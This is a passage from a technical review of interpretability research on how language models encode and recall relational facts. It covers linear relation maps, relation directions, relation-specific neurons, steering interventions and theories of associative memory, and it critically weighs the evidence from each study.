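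They also found higher similarity between relations for popular questions than for obscure ones, and concluded that the model has trouble distinguishing popular facts. At layer 78, the difference had a p-value of 0.097, which they accepted as significant at the 10% level but which is above the usual 5% threshold.

### From offsets to linear maps

The simplest geometric account of a relation is a single offset, a vector $b$ that can be added to any subject's vector to get its object's vector. This is often too simple, because many subjects can share an object. If adding $b$ to the vectors for Miles Davis and Louis Armstrong had to give the same vector for "trumpet", their vectors would have to be identical, but the model also has to distinguish the two men.

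A relation can be perfectly linear even when the offsets from subjects to objects have low cosines with one another. Suppose the first coordinate of a musician's vector represents the instrument and the second represents everything else. Davis is (1, 3), Armstrong is (1, −2) and Cat Stevens is (−1, 3), while "trumpet" is (1, 0) and "guitar" is (−1, 0). The offsets from musician to instrument are then (0, −3) for Davis, (0, 2) for Armstrong and (0, −3) for Stevens. The two trumpeters' offsets have a cosine of −1, and Davis's offset is the same as that of Stevens, a guitarist. But a matrix that keeps the first coordinate and sets the second to zero maps each musician to the right instrument.

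Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for such matrices in GPT-J, with further tests on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B. Let $s$ be the hidden state at the last subject token after some middle layer, and $o$ the last hidden state at the final prompt token. The rest of the model turns $s$ into $o$ through a complicated function $F$. Near a particular subject $s_0$, we can approximate this function by

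$$F(s) \approx F(s_0) + J\,(s - s_0)$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix that gives the rate at which each entry of $o$ changes with each entry of $s$. For each relation $r$, the researchers computed $J$ for eight examples and used the average as the matrix $W_r$. They averaged $F(s_i) - J_i s_i$ over the same examples to get a vector $b_r$. The full approximation is

$$o \approx \beta\,W_r\,s + b_r$$

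The constant $\beta$ corrects for the Jacobian underestimating how much $o$ changes between subjects, by a factor of about 2.5 to 4.3 in the four relations checked. For GPT-J, $\beta$ is set to 2.25.

They count the map as faithful for a subject if its highest-scoring token matches the model's own. They tested 47 relations covering over 10,000 facts, keeping only the facts the model got right. For 48% of the relations, the map was faithful for most subjects. Average faithfulness in GPT-J was 0.59, compared with 0.17 when $\beta$ was zero and the map ignored the subject. A single offset per relation did worse in every category of relation, as did a map from the subject's embedding. The embedding result fits the evidence from Geva and colleagues that early layers add attributes to the subject's state.

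Faithfulness varied widely between relations. It was above 0.9 for the superlatives of adjectives and about 0.85 for capitals, but only 0.41 to 0.46 for people's occupations. For the chief executives of companies, no linear method reached more than 6% at any layer, although GPT-J can name dozens of them. Faithfulness tended to be lowest for relations whose answers are people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that these relations have too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly in a single layer.

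The successes don't seem to depend on the prompts' wording. Four different prompts for capitals gave values between 0.84 and 0.87, and three for sports gave 0.78 to 0.81. The prompts included solved examples, which showed the relation before the subject appeared and could have affected the subject's state. To rule this out, the researchers applied the maps to states from prompts that contained only the subject, and got similar results. The same state for "Miles Davis" can therefore provide his instrument through one map and his native language through another. On this account, a relation corresponds to a way of reading the subject's state, and facts that share a relation don't need to lie close together.

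The maps work only over a range of layers. For the sport an athlete plays, faithfulness was high from about layer 7 to layer 17 and then dropped sharply. It didn't drop when the sport came straight after the athlete's name. This may be because the later layers at the subject token predict the next word, which is usually something like "plays".

A map can also recover an answer that the model doesn't give. Hernandez and colleagues wrote prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then had GPT-J complete the statement a third time. GPT-J gave the true answer only 2% of the time, but the map applied to the subject's state ranked it first in 54% of cases. A faithful map is therefore evidence about what the subject's state contains, not about how the model uses it. To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers inverted the maps and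 used them to change the subject's state. GPT-J then gave the different answer they had chosen 81% of the time on average.

### A direction for each answer

Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, used the inverted maps to find a direction for each combination of relation and object, such as "located in the country of France". They take the hidden states of the object, run the map backwards and average the results:

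$$\tilde{v}_o = \text{mean of } W_r^{\dagger}\,(o - b_r), \qquad v_o = \frac{\tilde{v}_o}{\lVert \tilde{v}_o \rVert}$$

Here $W_r^{\dagger}$ is an approximate inverse that keeps only the 192 strongest directions of $W_r$, since inverting the weak ones would mostly amplify noise. To classify a new subject, they pick the $v_o$ with the largest dot product with the subject's state. All the $v_o$ have length one, so this is also the $v_o$ with the highest cosine.

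They tested subjects that they hadn't used to find the directions. The test isn't possible for one-to-one relations such as capitals, because each answer has only one subject, so they left those out. Causality in the table is how often swapping one direction for another made the new answer more probable than the old one:

| Method | Accuracy, Llama-2-7B | Causality, Llama-2-7B | Accuracy, GPT-J | Causality, GPT-J |
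|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted map | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Inverted map, final-layer object | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Linear classifier (SVM) | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Average of subject states | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

Accuracy in Llama-2-7B was highest with the subject's state taken from layer 17 and the object's from layer 21. With the object's state taken from the final layer, accuracy was hardly better than an ordinary classifier's.

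Comparing a new city's state with the average state of known French cities, as in the last row, classifies it quite well, so subjects with the same answer do point in similar directions. But those averages are much less effective at changing the answer. An average also includes whatever else the subjects have in common, such as being large or European, and a classifier can use these shared features even if the model doesn't use them to name the country.

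### Distinct relations or shared properties

In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested whether the model represents each relation separately, as having a separate map for each one might suggest. They applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. A map specific to "landmark in country", for example, shouldn't give the right country for a food.

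With the original 47 relations in GPT-J, most maps did best on their own relation, but several scored above 0.7 on another. Christ and colleagues then assembled 79 relations chosen to overlap, and the scores formed blocks. Maps for relations whose answers are countries worked on each other's subjects, as did the maps for adjective antonyms and noun antonyms. Maps scored zero on relations from unrelated blocks. Similar blocks appeared in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-NeoX-20B. The researchers conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as the country associated with something, instead of individual relations.

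The country block is good evidence for this. A map that had learned only that answers should be countries could not choose the right country for an unfamiliar kind of subject. The gender block is weaker evidence. Maps for the stereotypical genders of occupations, personal characteristics and university degrees scored around 0.65 on each other's subjects, but always giving the more common of the two possible answers would be right at least half the time. Another block contains relations such as "theorem named after mathematician", where the map can succeed by copying part of the subject's name. Similarly, the map for a word's first letter worked on superlatives, probably because a superlative often starts with the same token as its adjective.

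Some expected groups didn't appear. Relations about age had nothing in common, and gender relations split into one block for roles and another for names. It is also unclear whether a map can separate two properties of the same type. A footballer born in France may play for Senegal, so a map for country of birth and a map for national team should give different answers for him. If both gave the same answer, that would be strong evidence that they extract only a general association with a country.

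The maps were also highly compressible. The 47 matrices for GPT-J contain about 788 million numbers, but a joint model with fewer than one million parameters could generate all of them and outperform maps compressed separately. The original 47 relations overlap little, so shared properties can't fully explain the compression. The joint model generalised only modestly. On new subjects in the larger dataset, it averaged 0.42, compared with 0.30 for always guessing a relation's most common answer. It could produce a map for a new relation only when it had trained on a very similar one.

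### Which components distinguish relations

The maps start from the subject's state, which in a subject-first prompt is the same whatever relation follows. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) looked at the position just before the object to find where the model distinguishes relations. They used natural sentences from the validation set of FewRel, a relation classification dataset. This set has 700 examples for each of 16 relations. Each prompt gave the sentence with the names blanked out and asked the model to fill them in. The model had therefore seen all the words that express the relation, including any after the object in the sentence, before it reached the object.

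They separated the output of attention into the contributions of individual heads. At position $t$, head $h$ adds

$$\Delta_h(t) = W_{O,h}\sum_j \text{Attn}_h(t,j)\,V_h(j)$$

to the residual stream. $V_h(j)$ is what the head reads from position $j$, $\text{Attn}_h(t,j)$ is the weight it gives to that position, and $W_{O,h}$ converts the total into the coordinates of the residual stream. Keeping only the term for the last subject token shows how much comes directly from the subject.

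For each test, they trained a linear classifier on five examples from each of five relations and applied it to new sentences, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. They ran this on four models, of which two are shown here:

| Features | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, separate heads | 91.09% | 89.66% |
| The same, passed through the MLP layer | 89.99% | 88.43% |
| Full state at the attention layer | 86.79% | 75.06% |
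| Full state at the MLP layer | 85.90% | 80.37% |
| Attention from the last subject token only, separate heads | 64.59% | 65.29% |

Separate heads gave the best results in all four models, but they also provided far more numbers to choose from, and the classifier used only the 3,000 that best identified each relation in the training examples. The model adds the heads' contributions together before any later layer reads them, so later layers may not be able to make the same distinctions.

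The subject-only result suggests that most of the information about the relation comes from other words, which fits the relation propagation that Geva and colleagues describe. But about 65% is well above chance, so the classification may rest partly on what kind of thing the subject is. This result doesn't show how much, because a head's weight on the subject depends on the state at the final position, which already reflects the relation.

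Some relations were harder to classify than others. Popovič and Färber report that performance correlates with how specific the relation is (estimated from the range of its possible objects), how connected its entities are to others, and how widely the signal is spread across heads. Hernandez and colleagues also suggest the range of objects as a factor for relations like company CEO, though the correlation doesn't mean that it causes the difficulty.

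Popovič and Färber also examined whether the classifiers relied on particular words. Only a small fraction of errors seemed to result from such shortcuts, so they infer that wording isn't the main basis for classification. However, looking at errors misses any shortcut that gives the right relation. Performance was also related to how similarly a relation's examples were worded, so the classifiers probably rely on wording to some extent.

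### Overlapping attributes in the periodic table

Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, compared the directions that represent different attributes of the same subjects. They gave Llama-3.1-70B prompts about attributes of the first 50 chemical elements, such as atomic number and group, with 11 wordings for each attribute. At each of the 80 layers, they trained a linear probe to predict the attribute's value from the state at the final prompt token. They then computed the cosine between the probe weights for each pair of attributes.

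These cosines were high in the early layers, fell, rose in the middle layers and fell again towards the end. Lei and Cooper attribute the early similarity to the prompts' shared tokens. This seems right, because in a plot of the states for atomic number, the prompts cluster by template in the first layer but by element at layer 50. Lei and Cooper think the middle layers hold related attributes in overlapping directions, which later layers separate.

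To check whether the overlap was meaningful, they compared the cosines with those of random vectors. But their formula gives a 99.9% interval for the average of many random cosines, which is much narrower than the range for a single one. In about 8,000 dimensions, 99.9% of single random cosines would fall between roughly −0.036 and 0.036. More importantly, the attributes are related. Atomic number and period, for example, tend to rise together, so probes for them could have similar weights even if the model did nothing to connect the two. But the relationship between the true values is the same at every layer, so it can't by itself explain why the overlap rises and falls.

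A second experiment supports the later separation without relying on cosines. Lei and Cooper trained probes to predict an element's group from prompts about its atomic number. Up to the middle layers, these probes did as well as probes that used prompts about the group itself, but in later layers they did much worse. The model seems to carry several attributes of an element through the middle layers and then drop those the prompt isn't about.

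This looks like the opposite of the pattern in Llama-2-70B, where similarity between relations was low in the middle and rose at the end, but both patterns could occur in the same model. The up-projections include everything that two prompts have in common, such as the format of the expected answer. A probe does not have to capture what is constant across its training prompts, because only the differences between them help predict an attribute.

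### Shared arrangement without a shared direction

Two sets of vectors can have the same internal arrangement while pointing in unrelated directions. Suppose one pair is (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0), and another is (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0.8, 0.6). The cosine within each pair is 0.8, but every cosine between the pairs is zero, so a test for shared directions alone would not detect the matching arrangement.

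In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of similarity in Gemma-2-2B. For example, they compared 18 words for states of water with the corresponding temperatures. They represented each concept as the average hidden state in texts that express it minus the average in texts that don't. Within each domain, they computed offsets such as "icy water" to "boiling water" or 1 °C to 100 °C, and measured the cosines between all pairs of offsets. They then tested whether ranking the pairs by cosine gave a similar order in both domains.

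At layer 10, the rank correlation was 0.62. Randomly reassigning the temperatures gave an average of 0.31, since offsets that share an endpoint are similar anyway, and 95% of the random values were below 0.41. The average cosine between corresponding offsets in the two domains was only 0.07. Three metaphors, including argument as war, gave broadly similar results, although one was no longer significant at this layer after the researchers removed one weak concept vector. The main findings also held in two 32-billion-parameter models.

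The comparison closest to relation types was the least successful. Cowley and colleagues matched roles across five professions, so that doctor and patient correspond to lawyer and client, but only 2 of the 10 pairs of professions were more alike than expected by chance. The professions' vectors were very similar, which may have hidden any common arrangement. The study is also correlational, so it can't show that the model uses these arrangements to answer questions.

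### Which groupings are well supported

The strongest evidence is for grouping by answer within a relation. Subjects such as French cities share a direction in the middle layers. This direction also identifies subjects that weren't used to find it, and changing it changes the model's answer. There is also good evidence for grouping by broader properties, such as country, if we exclude cases where the model could answer by guessing or copying. In both kinds of grouping, the type of answer is part of what the geometry represents, so it isn't an alternative explanation for the grouping.

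It is less certain that facts group by the relation itself. The classification results at the final position come from varied natural sentences, so a fixed template can't explain them, but the relations may also differ in their subjects and answers. In subject-first prompts, the masking rule prevents the last subject token from using the relation words that follow it, so grouping by relation at that token can reflect only the kind of subject. The similarity among creative relations in Llama-2-70B could come from subject type, answer type or wording, and the early overlap between attribute probes probably comes mostly from wording.

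The controls for wording and answer type would be most decisive if the relations also shared their subjects. "Capital of" and "largest city of" would work for countries like Australia and Turkey, where the two answers differ.

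## Interventions on relation directions and relation units

Vectors can cluster by relation even if the model never uses what they share. A layer multiplies a vector by a matrix $W$. If $Wu = 0$ for some direction $u$, the vector's component along $u$ cannot affect the result. If the same is true of every later layer, two relations could separate perfectly along $u$, and produce a large gap in cosine similarity, without affecting the model's answers.

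An experimenter can test whether the model uses a direction by changing it. If $u$ has length one and $h_A$ is the corresponding state from another prompt, the usual options are:

| Intervention | New state |
|---|---|
| Remove the component along $u$ | $h - (h \cdot u)\,u$ |
| Swap it for the component in $h_A$ | $h + (h_A \cdot u - h \cdot u)\,u$ |
| Move the state along $u$ | $h + \alpha u$ |

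In the earlier example with three coordinates, the second depends on the relation. If the third is 0.2 for France and −0.2 for Italy, the vector for France's capital is (10, 1, 0.2). Replacing its second coordinate with that of a language fact gives (10, −1, 0.2), the vector for France's official language. If the model uses this coordinate to represent the relation, its answer should change from "Paris" to "French". If it still answers "Paris", either the model doesn't use the coordinate or it also gets the relation from somewhere else.

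Removing the component gives (10, 0, 0.2). This removal is a weaker test because we can predict only that the model will do worse, and many kinds of damage would have that effect. The experimenter therefore needs to compare the result with that of an equally large random change and check that other relations still work.

### Transplanting a relation into another prompt

Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024), in *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, moved whole hidden states, rather than single directions, between prompts. To decide which states to move, they traced Mistral-7B-Instruct on prompts such as "Given France, the capital of this country is", adding noise to either the subject or the relation. At the final prompt token, restoring a state in layers 0 to 3 had no effect with either kind of noise. Restoring one in layers 4 to 15 helped only when the relation was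 noised, and from layer 16 it helped in both cases. Llama-2-7B-chat showed the same order, with a relation-only stage in layers 9 to 15. Geva and colleagues also found this order using attention knockout.

Suppose that one prompt asks for the capital of France and another asks for the currency of Japan. The researchers copied the final token's states from one prompt into the other, from the bottom layer up to a chosen layer, and let the model continue. In this example, the answer should become "Tokyo" if the copied states carry only the relation, but "Paris" if they carry the subject as well. The table gives the range of results over ten relations:

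| Last layer copied | New relation, original subject ("Tokyo") | Answer from the other prompt ("Paris") |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0% | 0% |
| 5–8 | 2.1–8.3% | 0% |
| 9–17 | 82.3–91.3% | 2.9–8.5% |
| 18–32 | 2.4–6.3% | 87.3–97.5% |

Transplants ending in layers 5 to 8 rarely worked, although the relation already had an effect there in the traces. This may be because later layers can still read the original relation from the prompt and overwrite what the researchers inserted.

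The success of the transplants in layers 9 to 17 is much stronger evidence than clustering, because the model combines the new relation with the subject already in the prompt. Wang and colleagues also plotted these states with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional vectors on a plane, and found a distinct cluster for each relation. However, a transplant replaces the entire vector, so it doesn't show that the part responsible for the clustering is the part that changes the answer.

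Answer type is a problem here too. No two of the ten relations share both a subject type and an answer type, so a state that encoded only "name a city" might be enough to get "Tokyo" from a prompt about Japan. Another experiment gives some evidence against this explanation. The researchers inserted relation states into questions about unrelated relations, for example to make the model answer "Berlin" to "What is the currency of Germany?" Two of the inserted relations, a superhero's true name and a superhero's enemy, have the same subject type and both have characters' names as answers. The model gave the intended answer 71.5% and 72.5% of the time for these two, compared with 79.5% to 91.8% for the other nine relations. Each figure comes from only ten subjects, but a state that encoded only "give a name" would be unlikely to do so well on both.

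The relation-only stage isn't a general feature of recall. It was less distinct when the subject came after the relation in the prompt. For grammatical tasks such as forming the past tense, the subject's effect appeared before the relation's.

### Switching off relation-specific neurons

If a relation depends on particular units in the model, disabling those units should impair recall of facts with that relation but not of other facts. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests this for 12 relations in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2. The paper counts each output of every matrix in the MLP layers as a neuron, which gives the smaller model 835,584 neurons.

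For each relation, the researchers ran prompts that expressed it and four times as many that expressed other relations. They averaged each neuron's output over the tokens of a prompt and ranked the neurons by how well this average identified the relation. Most of the top 3,000 were in the middle layers. They then set the outputs of these neurons to zero and tested the model on 50 facts whose subjects they hadn't used to find the neurons.

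Switching off relation neurons noticeably reduced accuracy for most relations, while switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference. The effect varied widely between relations. In the 7-billion-parameter model, switching off 50 neurons reduced accuracy on stars' constellations from 80% to 50%, but the model still got about 20% of people's occupations right with 50,000 neurons off.

Few facts seemed to depend on a small, fixed group of neurons. Across the 12 relations, the smaller model answered 103 prompts correctly with the top 1,000 neurons off but incorrectly with the top 3,000 off. When the researchers switched off only the additional 2,000, the model got 25 of these prompts wrong. It could apparently answer the other 78 with either group off, but not with both off. Such redundancy complicates causal tracing in the same way.

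Switching off one relation's neurons also affected other relations. Some effects had an obvious connection, as when the neurons for an athlete's sport also mattered for the athlete's position, though not the other way round. Others were less expected, as when the neurons for constellations affected accuracy on the continents of landmarks in both models. In other cases, accuracy rose. Without the neurons for company CEOs, both models did slightly better on company headquarters. Without the neurons for the countries of landmarks, the smaller model did better on their continents, but the larger model did worse.

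Liu and colleagues argue that the losses must come from the relation itself, because the facts used to find the neurons and the facts used to test them shared no subjects or objects. But both sets used the same prompt templates, so some of these neurons may simply respond to words like "CEO". To test whether the neurons worked only in English, the researchers translated the prompts into five other languages. Accuracy usually fell there too, so a purely English cue is unlikely to be the main explanation. There were exceptions, such as in the larger model, where switching off the neurons for the countries of landmarks greatly reduced accuracy in English but not in German.

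Translation keeps the same types of subject and answer, so it can't rule out that the neurons respond to those types instead of the relation. The researchers used the same ranking method to find neurons for types of subject, such as companies. These overlapped with the neurons for some matching relations, including company CEO, but most neurons appeared in only one of the two groups. The relation neurons therefore don't just detect the type of subject, but they may still respond partly to the type of answer.

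### Separate components for concepts and relations

Switching neurons off shows what the model loses without them, but not whether they can make it answer about a different relation. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, tested for both effects, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that express a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set, here 16,384 per layer.

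For each prompt, the method takes the five most active features at every token and layer. It links two features in neighbouring layers if their activity across the prompt has a correlation above 0.9, and removes features that are active in many unrelated texts. Each group of features that remains connected is called a component. For example, a prompt about China's capital had one component for China and another for capitals.

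To change the relation, the researchers set the features in the "capital" component to zero and increased those in the "language" component. The model then answered a question about China's capital with "Chinese". They could also change the country, or both at once. The success rates come from prompts with a different wording from the ones used to find the components:

| What the researchers changed | Country facts | Word translation | Verb changes |
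|---|---|---|---|
| Concept (country, word or verb) | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

The low figure for relations between verbs combines very different results. Changing the relation to "first letter" worked 81% of the time and changing it to "capitalise" 31% of the time, but changing it to "synonym", "antonym" or "past tense" never worked. Deng and colleagues suggest that synonyms and antonyms fail because they have no single correct answer, and that forming the past tense is too general an operation to have its own component.

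Answer type could also explain these results. Capitals, currencies and languages are different kinds of answer, and so are French and German words, but synonyms, antonyms and past tenses are all verbs. A component that promotes a class of answers would therefore work well in the first two tasks and fail on the three verb relations. Deng and colleagues describe the successful components as promoting words relevant to the target fact, such as cities or currencies.

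This might also help explain where the components are. Eight of the ten country components began in the first layer, as did all the components for words and verbs. Relation components were mostly in later layers, and for country facts they covered only the last quarter to half of the model. But Wang and colleagues found states that carried the relation in the lower half of Mistral. The two results are compatible if the relation reaches the final token fairly early and later features turn it into a preference for cities or currencies. However, the models and methods also differ, and keeping only the five most active features per token could hide earlier relation features.

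The country-fact components were fairly specific, since removing them left accuracy at 100% on verbs and 93% on translation. Removing the verb components did more general damage, reducing accuracy on country facts to 73%. These results come from small datasets (ten countries, eleven words and eight verbs), and the researchers selected the components by hand. They chose the country-fact components partly because removing them changed the output in a suitable way, so the steering results aren't fully independent of the selection.

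### Whether cosine predicts which vectors can replace each other

If cosine similarity measures something the model uses, two vectors with high cosine similarity should have similar effects on the model's answers. The evidence on whether they do is mixed.

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, studied function vectors, which are meant to make a model perform a task without being shown any examples. To make one, Nadaf took the average hidden state at the final prompt token in prompts with solved examples and subtracted the average in prompts without them:

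$$v = \text{mean}\big(h_{\text{with examples}}\big) - \text{mean}\big(h_{\text{without examples}}\big)$$

Adding this vector to the residual stream should then make the model give, for example, a country's capital. Nadaf tested whether a vector from one prompt template worked on another, using 12 tasks with eight templates each and six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Eight templates give 56 ordered pairs for each task and model, or 4,032 in total.

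The task alone explained 40% to 58.5% of the variance in how well the vectors transferred between templates. Adding the cosine between the two templates' vectors increased this by at most 1.1 percentage points. A vector's performance on its own template was a much better predictor and correlated at 0.80 to 0.93 with its performance on the other templates.

Cosine is therefore a poor guide to which vectors for a given task will transfer. But all the cosines compare vectors for the same task, so the result doesn't show whether cosine can distinguish one relation from another. If every wording of "capital of" gave a similar vector and most of these vectors transferred, cosine would have little variation to predict.

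Nadaf also reports thousands of cases per model in which the cosine was above 0.80 but accuracy was below 40%. These cases are less striking than they sound because, on three of the tasks, function vectors in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B averaged only about 36% accuracy even on their own templates. Most transfers on those tasks would therefore count as failures whatever the cosine. The study is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and only three of its tasks (capitals, English–Spanish translation and the colours of objects) count as factual.

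*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) reports a case where high cosines did accompany similar effects. The facts were in the prompt, as in "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear", so the experiment doesn't test facts stored in the weights. Zhou measured how the state at the final prompt token changed when the question switched from Alice to Bob, and averaged the change over many lists of facts. Adding this average to the final-token state for a question about the first fact in a new list often made the model answer with the second fact instead.

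The vector seems to represent the order in which the prompt mentions the facts. In one test, Zhou rearranged the facts so that the same two questions referred to different positions in the list. In Qwen2.5-7B, when the question switched between people, the vector for the original positions produced the intended answer 9.0% of the time, compared with 69.7% for the vector for the new positions.

Zhou computed these vectors separately for six relations, including "eats", "owns" and "visited". Vectors for the same change of position had cosines of 0.79 to 0.96 across relations, compared with 0.18 to 0.38 for different changes. Zhou then replaced each relation's vector with the one from "eats", rescaled to the appropriate length. In every case, the success rate stayed within five percentage points of the rate with the relation's own vector.

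Cosines of this size don't guarantee such close agreement. If two vectors have the same length and a cosine of $c$, the length of their difference is $\sqrt{2 - 2c}$ times that length. That factor is 0.28 for a cosine of 0.96 and 0.65 for a cosine of 0.79. Much of the difference between two relations' vectors therefore had little effect on the answer.

The vectors had similar directions, but their effectiveness varied by model. A relation's own vector succeeded 72% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B, 47% in Gemma-3-4B and 18% in Llama-3.1-8B. The high cosines aren't evidence of relation clustering. Both questions in each comparison use the same relation, so Zhou's subtraction of one state from the other removes anything the relation contributes equally to both. The remaining difference is similar across relations because it isn't specific to any of them.

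Zhou's experiments use cosine to separate vectors that have different functions, and the gap between matching and non-matching vectors is wide. Nadaf's use it to rank vectors that are all meant to have the same function. Cosine could be useful for telling functions apart and still be nearly useless for ranking vectors that share one.

### Directions that open an unused pathway

Changing a direction can alter the answer as intended even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. This is most likely when researchers search for a direction by gradient descent and keep whichever one has the desired effect. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how this can happen.

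Suppose a state has two coordinates, and is (1, 0) for a prompt about capitals and (−1, 0) for a prompt about languages. The next layer's output doesn't depend on the first coordinate. Increasing the second would shift that output towards capitals, but the second coordinate is always 0. The relations therefore separate perfectly, with a cosine of −1, but replacing the whole language state with the capital state doesn't change the next layer's output.

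Now suppose that the experimenter swaps only the component along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The capital state has a component of $1/\sqrt{2}$ along $v$ and the language state has $-1/\sqrt{2}$, so the swap adds $\sqrt{2}\,v$, or (1, 1):

$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The second coordinate is now 1, and the next layer favours capitals. But $v$ combines a "disconnected" direction, which differs between the prompts but has no effect, with a "dormant" one, which could have an effect but doesn't differ between them, so it would be a mistake to conclude that $v$ represents the relation.

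MLP layers can contain many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 XL, $W_{proj}$ maps a 6,400-entry vector to a 1,600-entry one, so at least 4,800 dimensions of its input have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 using the task about John and Mary. It seemed to represent the order of the two names, but it was in an MLP layer that earlier research had found to contribute very little to the task.

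They found the same effect in factual recall, where swapping a single direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one edit of the weights. An edit could therefore work by activating a dormant pathway, whether or not the layer stores the fact. This could explain why Hase and colleagues were able to edit facts in layers where causal tracing found weak effects.

#### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. They argue that hidden states naturally vary along directions the next layer ignores, so a good representation may include such directions.

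Their main example is a network from the original paper. It turns a number $x$ into the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$ and multiplies it by the output weights (0, 2, 1), which gives $x$ again. The third coordinate carries the number to the output, so (0, 0, 1) should be a legitimate direction. To test a direction, Makelov and colleagues remove the part that the output weights map to zero and check whether the rest still has the same effect. For (0, 0, 1), the rest is (0, 0.4, 0.2). An intervention meant to change $x$ from 1 to 5 gives 5 with the full direction but only 1.8 with the remaining part. The test therefore rejects a direction that both sides consider legitimate.

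This result depends on using (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its reduced length. Rescaled to length one, it also gives 5, so (0, 0, 1) passes. But then the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which Makelov and colleagues consider illusory in this network, passes too. Either way, the test fails to separate the good direction from the bad one in this example, so the criticism of the test holds. This doesn't show that the two directions explain how the network works equally well.

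Wu and colleagues also question the experimental evidence. In the task with two names, swapping the supposedly illusory directions in MLP layers produced the intended answer at most 4.2% of the time, although GPT-2 normally gets 91.6% of these prompts right. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured changes in the logit difference, which can be large even when the model's top answer stays the same. Wu and colleagues think the low success rate suggests that the search found no relevant structure.

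Geiger co-authored both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). The two sides agree on the algebra, and disagree mainly about whether we can learn something about the model from a dormant pathway, one that appears only under intervention. This matters for identifying which directions a model uses to recall facts, because an ordinary run never activates such a pathway.

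Makelov and colleagues think that swaps in the residual stream are less prone to this problem. This is plausible, since a direction there is disconnected only if it affects none of the later layers. Still, the directions that Chanin and colleagues derived from inverted maps have the same two properties, since they distinguish between subjects and can change the answer. Comparing the effect of swapping a single direction with the effect of swapping the whole state is a useful check. If swapping the direction changes the answer but swapping the whole state doesn't, as in the example with two coordinates, the effect probably comes from a combination of values that the model wouldn't normally produce.

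## Two theories of storage and the evidence each predicts

Interventions on hidden states can show which states and directions a model uses to recall a fact, but they don't show how the weights store it. The two main theories of storage are associative memory and geometric memory. In an associative memory, the MLP or attention matrices work as a lookup table, and the embeddings are arbitrary labels for its entries. In a geometric memory, the learned embeddings contain the facts, and the other weights only have to read them out. Most of the direct evidence comes from small models that researchers train from scratch on synthetic facts, because this lets them control exactly what the model learns and how.

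### Associative memory

As in ROME, the memory maps keys to values. In its simplest form, it is a single matrix that adds up one outer product (a column vector times a row vector) for each of $F$ facts:

$$W = \sum_{j=1}^{F} v_j k_j^T, \qquad Wq = \sum_{j=1}^{F} v_j\,(k_j \cdot q)$$

In the second equation, we multiply the matrix by a query $q$. Each value appears in the output in proportion to the overlap between its key and the query. If the keys have length one and are at right angles to each other, the query $k_1$ returns exactly $v_1$.

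Overlapping keys cause interference. Suppose the value for Paris is (1, −1) with key (1, 0), and the value for Tokyo is (1, 1) with key (0.6, 0.8). The query (1, 0) then returns (1, −1) + 0.6 × (1, 1), or (1.6, −0.4). The dot product of this output is 2.0 with Paris and 1.2 with Tokyo, so the answer is still right, but its lead over Tokyo is 0.8 instead of the 2.0 it would be without overlap. With enough overlapping facts, some answers will be wrong.

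An MLP can reduce this interference. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, constructed one directly from a list of facts, without training:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = B\,(Ax \odot Gx), \qquad B = \sum_{j=1}^{F} v_j\,(Ak_j \odot Gk_j)^T$$

$A$ and $G$ are random matrices, and $B$ is the same sum of outer products as before, with a longer feature vector in place of each key. The overlap between two feature vectors is roughly proportional to the square of the overlap between their keys. In the example, the overlap falls from 0.6 to 0.36 and the margin rises to 1.28.

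If the keys and values are spread evenly in all directions, this MLP can store $F$ facts with on the order of $F \log F$ parameters. This growth rate is about the best possible if each parameter has a fixed number of bits, because choosing one of $F$ values for each of $F$ keys takes $F \log_2 F$ bits, or about 10,000 bits for 1,000 facts and 22,000 for 2,000. Clustered keys or values increase the interference, so storing the same number of facts takes more parameters. Even the best construction needs 6 to 10 times as many parameters as an MLP trained by gradient descent to store the same number of facts. The constructions therefore show what an MLP can store, but they don't show how a trained MLP stores it.

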